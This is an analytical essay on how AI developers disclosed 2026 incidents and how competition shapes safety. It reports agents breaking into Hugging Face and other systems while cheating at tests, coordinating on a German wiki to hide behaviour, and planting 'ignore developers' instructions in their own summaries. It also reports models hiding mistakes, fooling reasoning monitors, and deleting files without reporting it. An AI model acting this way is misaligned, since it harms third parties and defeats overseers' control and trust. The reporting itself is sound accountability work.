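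Anthropic's candour certainly brought it bad publicity. Nobody seems to have measured whether it also lost customers, investors or staff. There is little sign that the backlash made other companies disclose less. Goldman's examples of secrecy came before the backlash. Google had published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model.

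Four months after the backlash, OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research published evidence of deceptive behaviour in advanced models. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classes the research as a hazard, although nobody had been harmed. OpenAI added to its own record by publishing the research, as it did by publishing its figures on suicidal users.

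A developer risks fairly little by admitting that its model committed blackmail in a fictional company, because there are no victims who could sue and the developer can present the result as proof that its tests work. The events of 2026 were a harder test of developers' openness, because models broke into the computers of real organisations.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI system acting on its own had broken into some of its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company had called in forensic specialists and law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

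Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which had been trying to cheat in a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the models' activity, and they connected it with the breach the next day.

OpenAI announced that connection one day after making it, which is very fast, and apparently before anyone had publicly named the company. But silence would have been unusually risky, because the breach was already public and Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events for its specialists to study.

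Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) using an improvised message board, and other cases of agents using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. GM's ignition-switch inquiries failed in a similar way, because the relevant facts did not reach the people who could act on them. The facts took about eight weeks to come together at OpenAI and most of a decade at GM.

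OpenAI's July statement did not mention the May warnings, which its writers may not yet have known about. It said that the company's security team had discovered the activity internally, and its title presented the affair as a partnership with Hugging Face to address an incident.

On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation of the incident, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during it. The full technical report appeared almost a month later.

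OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and stressed how advanced the models' skills were. Such an admission may also impress buyers who want a capable model, so it could harm a developer less than admitting an ordinary blunder. OpenAI disclosed less flattering facts in its August account. It had not monitored the models' written reasoning during these tests, and it found that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

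### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's announcement led the company to check its own hacking tests. On Thursday 23 July staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and they stopped all hacking tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday they had found three incidents in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. They notified the three organisations on Monday, and Anthropic told the public on Thursday 30 July.

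This disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The incidents, the earliest from April, occurred in six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic could probably have kept them secret with little risk of exposure, at least until it told the victims.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents turned out to be too favourable to its models. Claude had been told during the tests that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' conduct, and said that Claude had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. It also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

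A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also named two faults in the models. They had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its original account of what Claude had believed. Researchers had changed the record of the incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, then re-run Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, from points partway through. The model still took harmful actions, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied only on what Claude had said to make "such strong claims" about what Claude believed.

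Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew in July that its explanation was wrong, so this was probably a mistake and not concealment. It had published within a week and later said that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its analysis. But the mistake favoured the company, as early explanations by the company at fault probably tend to. The correction is good evidence of openness because outsiders lacked the access to run those experiments. However, Anthropic knew that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would soon investigate and might well have reached the same conclusion.

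The September post also reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff found its records in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude did the second stage of that scan, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first. An automated reviewer can be fooled, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's written reasoning would have convinced one of the company's new monitors that nothing was wrong.

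Some reports of Claude's misbehaviour came from outside Anthropic. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its own tests. In September the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic had withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). The two events may be unconnected, but withholding a model from an independent tester makes outsiders less likely to find its faults before release.

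### The German wiki

Reuters reported the clearest case of exposure on 4 September. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) described more than 15,000 edits that AI agents had made, starting in May, to DseWiki, a German site for programmers. The agents used the site as a message board to share advice on cheating at tasks and hiding their behaviour. Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for stray agents. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link with OpenAI.

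Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so the episode did not belong in the report on that breach. It also said that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents, and objected that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication.

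OpenAI then confirmed the episode. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the company did not say in its statement what it had known or when. OpenAI argued that the behaviour resembled cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

The argument about resemblance has some merit, because OpenAI's August account described agents that left notes on outside systems, which other agents then found and used to work together. But the account did not name the wiki, and a reader could not have guessed that thousands of messages had piled up on somebody else's website, where a moderator had been deleting pages since June. If Reuters' sources are right about the timing, OpenAI concealed a failure it knew about.

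The claim about standards is partly right too. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that a European code of practice signed by OpenAI sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covered identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them outside the company, but OpenAI had no clear rule for strange failures that were less serious. That could explain why staff were unsure whether they had to report the wiki, but it does not explain why the company left the case out when two members of Congress asked.

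The two were Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, who had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that the company had refused to answer. OpenAI did report the wiki to the European Commission, possibly because European law required it. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when, so it may have known about the wiki before the public did.

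### Six more cases and a timetable

In its reply to the Reuters story, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). Twelve days after the story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six more cases. Misalignment is when a model acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it.

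*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented missing data, searched for other people's credentials and uploaded files to public websites without asking. The earliest behaviour dated from October 2025. OpenAI said it had observed all six in the previous six months, so it probably noticed some of them long after they happened.

Under the new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need no investigation within six business days and those that need a little within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

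The targets look less demanding when applied to the summer's events. The Hugging Face breach and the German wiki both involved third parties, so both would probably have gone on the slow track. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice in such cases, but that legal and security obligations can delay the details. OpenAI also decides which cases qualify, and outsiders cannot count the ones it rejects. Anthropic, which had no published target in July, announced its first three incidents four business days after finding them. It said in September that it was also setting up a regular process, with criteria for what to report and when.

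Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting "voluntarily". No American law required the framework, but OpenAI announced it only after the wiki was exposed. The promise is still useful because anyone who learns when staff flagged a case can check whether OpenAI met its own target. A company that breaks a public promise to report will also probably lose more from exposure than one that made no promise.

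### Outside investigators and three dismissals

Both developers let outsiders examine their incidents. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the two published their own report on the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, which gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. That permission matters because employees often know about a failure before anyone else, as the fraud cases showed.

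OpenAI has been the site of a dispute over what employees may tell such investigators. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers who had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety group. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October.

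OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say what the three had shared.

OpenAI had said it fired Korbak over how Korbak communicated with METR, but Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. They also wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues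 afraid to speak.

Both sides' accounts could be accurate. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, dated January 2026, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and a researcher could break that rule while trying to help a safety investigation. Whether these three did depends on what they passed on and what permission they had, and neither side has published enough to settle it.

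Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may disclose will share less with outside investigators, and fewer will risk talking to a reporter. The wiki story relied partly on people with inside knowledge. If such people become more cautious, OpenAI's failures are less likely to be exposed, which weakens one of its main reasons to announce them itself. OpenAI could reduce that danger by publishing exactly what its staff may tell METR, as Anthropic did in outline.

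### Did the developers become more careful?

OpenAI said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August. Later that month, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, according to Nolan (2026).

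OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their rules. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to stop the activity that triggered it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It requires monitoring of models' reasoning during training and during tests that let its more capable models use tools. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It also asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to stricter precautions.

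Publicity cannot explain all of this, because some of the work predates the July incidents. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, after its checks fell behind, and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. Its August post is still useful evidence, because in it Anthropic admitted that this earlier work had missed the tests where the incidents occurred.

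Outsiders have little evidence on whether the models themselves behave better. Anthropic simulated the situation from the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The company warned that the simulation may not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may also be due to changes Anthropic made before July.

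OpenAI's release decisions are mixed evidence. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, although its own tests had found that the model's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The company published that finding but did not fix the problem before release. A few weeks later it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

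ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) attributes OpenAI's delay of the model to concerns its researchers raised. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for safety. Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the company probably did not do it just for show. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

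One of the six cases from September concerned another unreleased Astra model. According to Fried and Sabin, the model had slipped instructions into the summaries it wrote for its own later use, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Chen blamed weak internal controls and faster model progress than OpenAI had expected, and said that the industry was not yet ready to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have seen those summaries, so the public depends on the company to report whether a repair has worked.

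### How much did they volunteer?

In one smaller case in the table, on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which treated it as spam. Anthropic itself disclosed the incident.

| Failure | Who told the public first | How long the developer had known | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | One day, though some staff had seen warning signs in May | The victim's announcement |
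| Three Claude break-ins | Anthropic, 30 July | Six days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude in a British test | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | Not public | The tester's own report |
| German wiki | Reuters, 4 September | Reportedly weeks | Exposure |
| Fourth Claude break-in | Anthropic, 9 September | Since August | Gathering records for METR |
| Six OpenAI cases | OpenAI, 16 September | Up to six months | Exposure of the wiki |
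| False police tip | Anthropic, by 10 October | Not public | None known |

The developers were first to tell the public in four of the seven cases. Only the disclosure of the false police tip had no obvious outside prompt, and by then both companies had committed to regular reporting. Those commitments may be the most useful result of the summer's publicity if the companies keep them when they have worse incidents to report.

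OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and gave that announcement as its reason. A rival's admission makes a company's own exposure more likely, because journalists and researchers start looking, as the team that found the German wiki did. It also makes announcing less damaging, because a second break-in is less shocking than the first and the company can present its own as milder. Goldman had feared in 2025 that candour would make rivals more secretive, but the opposite happened between these two companies.

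Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found signs that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website. The same day, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways, but that it had found no evidence of a compromise. The next day, it announced a new pause in training. Transluce also found failed attempts on a Canadian government site, which it did not confidently attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing those findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

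### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published comparable reports since. They may have had no such incidents, particularly if they run fewer tests of this kind, or they may not have searched their records, or they may have found incidents and kept them quiet. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, which is why Dye's model predicts that they will not be able to infer from a company's silence that it is hiding something.

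In a hypothetical group of eight developers, six have had an incident like Anthropic's, and three of those six report it. Of the five companies that stay silent, three have had an incident. A company's silence therefore lowers the chance that it has had one only from 75% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the 75% is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both found several cases once they looked.

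Outside detection may also favour developers whose agents are harder to trace. The agents on the German wiki were easy to trace because many used OpenAI's name. If agents don't identify their developer, researchers would be in the position Transluce was in with the Canadian site, where it saw suspicious activity but could not confidently attribute it to a company. Google, Meta and xAI could settle part of the question by stating how many test records they had searched, how they had searched them, and what they had found.

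## Does competition make companies safer or more secretive?

Competitors can push one another towards openness. Anthropic, for example, searched its records in July 2026 because a rival had admitted to a break-in. More often, competition works through customers. It makes a company careful about faults that its customers notice and dislike, but more tolerant of faults that they don't mind or that hurt only other people. Rivals also give a company reasons to keep its safety research to itself.

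### Somewhere else to go

A company without rivals loses few customers after a scandal because they have no alternative. Rivals therefore increase the reputational penalty, but they also push prices down, which shrinks the premium that makes a good reputation worth protecting. The invented figures below combine the two effects.

| Market | Yearly profit per customer | Customers who leave after a scandal | Loss per existing customer |
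|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $100 | 5% | $5 |
| Two good rivals | $50 | 40% | $20 |
| Many near-identical rivals | $5 | 90% | $4.50 |

With these figures, the penalty for failure is about four times as large in a market with a few strong firms as in a monopoly or a crowded market. Theory supports at least the smaller penalty in crowded markets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews models in which reputation makes firms more careful, and finds that the effect weakens as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike.

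Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, which by this reasoning should make them careful. Trout thinks the race between them matters more. In early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected enormous profits later. Those profits give a developer a lot to lose if its reputation is ruined. But a rare disaster may never happen, whereas releasing a model early brings in users at once, and a startup that spends more than it earns can lose its funding soon after it falls behind.

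Competition still encourages some kinds of safety. Customers avoid unreliable models, so a developer that stopped its model inventing facts would win business from competitors, but safeguards against rare catastrophes win hardly any. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous abilities or run them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The press reports are the better evidence because they describe companies' behavior, while the survey measures only researchers' opinions.

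Competition also affects whether a company announces a fault, because a company that does so alone may lose customers to rivals that have the same fault but keep quiet. The risk is probably smaller for a company that follows a rival's admission, as Anthropic did.

Wanting to be known as the safest company can encourage secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why developers might withhold safety work, suggests that a company could gain from being "the only safe lab" and would lose that advantage by publishing its methods. A company might also hide a technique it finds too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. The essay is partly speculative, and it acknowledges that lack of time probably explains most unpublished work.

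There is some evidence that competition leads AI companies to hold back research. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of publishing work that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. Accounts of OpenAI differ. Steven Adler described resistance there to papers that drew attention to extreme risks, while Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, wrote that it published most of its work on those risks.

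The essay also describes interviews with people in the driverless-car industry, some of whom saw crash data as a competitive asset. One called data "the new gold". A company that keeps such data to itself may make its own cars safer, but, as with a quiet fix, its rivals learn nothing.

### What garages gave their customers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emissions controls work. Car owners want a pass, and the harm from a wrongly granted one falls on everyone who breathes the exhaust. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied whether garages with more rivals passed more cars.

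The state sets the price of a test, about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. They earn much more from servicing a car for years than from testing it, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year. A dishonest mechanic can erase the fault codes in the car's computer just before the test.

Bennett and his co-authors used 28 million tests carried out at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. For each station they counted the others within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. In simplified form, their model is

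chance of passing = β × number of nearby stations + car's make, model, age and mileage + neighbourhood + year

Each extra station nearby raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points before adjusting for other influences, and by about 0.09 points afterwards. Only 7% of cars failed, so an increase of 0.07 points means that stations passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect of each extra rival shrank as the number of rivals grew, but remained positive up to the sixth.

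Stations that are close together might pass more cars for innocent reasons, or might simply learn tricks from one another. Three further comparisons make competition the likelier cause:

- **Stations without customers.** Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. Having more stations nearby did not raise their pass rates.
- **Cars that are easier to cheat on.** The rules for cars built up to 2000 let more of the computer's self-checks be incomplete, which makes erased codes harder to spot. Competition raised pass rates more for those cars.
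- **Customers who rarely switch.** Owners of luxury cars were less likely to change garage, and competition had little effect on their pass rates.

New stations were also more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, probably because they had few regular customers. The state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010, so a station that cheated had only a small chance of losing its business.

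A separate study of carmakers supports the link between competition and cheating. Researchers compared on-road emissions with the legal limits and found more cheating where competition was fiercer, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

AI companies have similar customers. Some people want a chatbot that refuses less, or an image generator that will undress a stranger in a photograph, and a strict company will lose them to a lax one. Third parties bear the harm. The New York study found its effect where the state had fixed prices. Free chatbots also have a fixed price, zero, so companies compete for their users mainly on how the chatbots behave. The comparison is weaker for flattery, because it mostly harms the users who enjoy it.

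### One reputation for a whole industry

Outsiders who can't tell which firms are careful tend to judge them all together. In Jean Tirole's model of shared reputations (*A Theory of Collective Reputations*, 1996), people see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they rely partly on how the group has behaved. Members of a group with a bad reputation gain little from honesty, so more of them cheat, which keeps the reputation bad. New members inherit it, and it can persist after everyone who caused it has left.

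A good shared reputation creates a different problem, because firms benefit from it even if they do nothing to maintain it. Suppose a catastrophe at any one of five AI developers would cost the five together $100 billion in lost business, split equally. A $1 billion safeguard would lower one developer's chance of causing a catastrophe by two percentage points. That would save the industry $2 billion on average but the developer only $0.4 billion, so no developer buys the safeguard.

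If outsiders could tell the firms apart, the developer at fault would lose $60 billion and the other four would lose $10 billion each. The safeguard would then save its buyer $1.2 billion, more than it costs. Neither calculation includes the victims' losses, so even an industry that acted as one firm would spend too little on safety.

Trout argues that frontier developers face this problem with rare disasters, because a single one could turn the public against the whole industry while each developer bears only part of that loss. No such disaster has happened, so the argument rests on theory and comparisons with other industries. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI systems, but that interest doesn't affect the logic.

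Trout adds that the danger would remain even if developers had good intentions. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with three developers and 40% with ten.

### Nuclear plants and chemical factories

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute gives owners report cards and recommendations, and relies mainly on peer pressure. But owners must also belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's own insurer, which uses the institute's inspections when setting premiums. In one case described by Trout, the institute got two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information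 to the federal regulator.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. For years the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used public records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms. Members had been dirtier than average for their line of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. Dirty firms could apparently improve their reputations by joining, without having to clean up.

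The nuclear industry had real inspections, an insurer that used the results and a regulator that could close a plant. Another advantage was that American power companies in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so sharing a safety lesson did not help a competitor take their customers. Chemical companies did compete, as AI developers do.

Mutual inspection made nuclear plants safer but did little to make the industry more open. The institute doesn't publish its plant ratings. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence damaging to both began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Companies that share a reputation have a reason to prevent one another's accidents, but also to help hide them.

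The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In 2025 those four agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new dangerous abilities. The forum has also published guidance on bringing in outside assessors "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to each company. Trout thinks the forum is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute, and mentions competition law as one obstacle.

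OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to mutual inspection in 2025, when each tested the other's public models for problems such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, and both published the results. This was a pilot between two companies that already led the industry on safety tests, and neither could punish the other for a bad result.

### Promises that depend on rivals

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing the most serious risks of their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies typically name dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the precautions the company will take when a model gets close to having them. Three leading developers have since made some of those precautions depend on what their competitors do.

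In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any such adjustment.

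In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take extra precautions, if a model approached a dangerous ability before the right protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that some protections do society little good unless the whole field uses them.

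In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest change when it dropped its promise to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

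Critics reply that a promise is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), written before Anthropic's revision, found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without clear justification and kept discretion over the most important decisions.

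The companies' argument is reasonable for misuse but weak for accidents. If a rival releases a model that will explain how to make a weapon, criminals will use that model, so one developer's strict safeguards protect hardly anyone. But the models that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations did so without any criminal's help. A developer that keeps its own models from doing this prevents those break-ins, however careless its rivals are. A company could therefore limit its clause about competitors to misuse.

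Such clauses also make the least careful company more influential. If three developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a competitor drops it, a fourth that has promised nothing can free the other three by dropping it. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, particularly the requirement to announce any adjustment, because outsiders could then judge whether the rival's release justified it.

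A strict promise can also make a company less open, as Holden Karnofsky implied when he defended the Anthropic revision. A developer that must act on any danger it finds has a reason to avoid finding one. The new policy weakens Anthropic's obligation to act on a danger, which also gives it less reason to hide one.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind also supported a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each made this support conditional on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

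### Can buyers tell developers apart?

Firms that share a reputation free-ride less when outsiders can tell which ones are careful. Several organisations now publish scorecards of AI developers, and three of the best known measure quite different things.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

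The rise and fall are hard to interpret because the index's methods changed each year. In 2023 the researchers searched for the information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit it, and some disclosed information for the first time. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies. The index also measures only openness, so IBM's 95 isn't evidence that its models are safer.

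The Future of Life Institute also tries to grade safety in its index. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, so a company that successfully hid a safety incident would keep its grade. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey, which five of the nine did, and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence that the institute itself organised. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the public knew that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems.

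Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes 17 tests of how models behave, one of which records how often an AI agent cheats at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

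Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reported that downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But xAI's Grok 4.7 was worse than those models, at 50.9%.

Small gaps in this ranking mean little. A model's score is its average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8%. One that cheated in every run of a single scenario would score 4%, close to Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1%. Adding or removing one scenario could therefore reorder the best models, but it couldn't close the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

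Detecting cheating is also difficult. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants opportunities for cheating that a program can detect automatically. The UK AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A model that hides its cheating well could look honest on a test that relies on judges.

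OpenAI's result came four months after the Hugging Face breach, and the publicity may have led the company to train cheating out of its models. But an earlier Astra model's written reasoning had become less reliable for detecting misbehaviour, so some of the improvement could come from the model hiding its cheating better.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it advertises testing services to the kind of companies it ranks. Its 2 December changelog also mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating test, which suggests that Meta, itself a developer, contributed in some way. Gray Swan has an independence policy. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

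| Scorecard | Who runs it | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers | What companies disclose | Questions and companies change between editions |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit | Policies, tests and disclosures | Relies on what companies reveal |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, which sells testing | Models' behaviour in set tasks | Few scenarios, and cheating is hard to detect |

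Buyers who read all three could reasonably conclude that xAI does badly on every count. For the other companies, reputation is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Customers who trust or avoid every Google model because of the company's reputation are making a smaller version of the mistake of judging all AI companies by one.

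### Businesses, consumers and people who download models

A large business can test a model on its own work before signing a contract and record every answer afterwards. If it finds a fault, it can threaten to leave, and the developer may fix the fault privately to keep the contract. Other customers may never hear of it, particularly if the contract includes a confidentiality clause. Business customers can therefore put strong pressure on a developer to make its product safer while putting very little pressure on it to be open about faults.

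Business customers also face risks that consumers don't. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company building on a developer's model becomes responsible for adding safeguards that the developer's own app may already include. Trout argues that businesses find it very hard to foresee how a model will behave once they use it widely. Insurers have begun to sell policies covering AI failures, which gives them a reason to check a model before insuring its use. Insurance prices could give smaller businesses, which can't run their own tests, some idea of which models are riskier.

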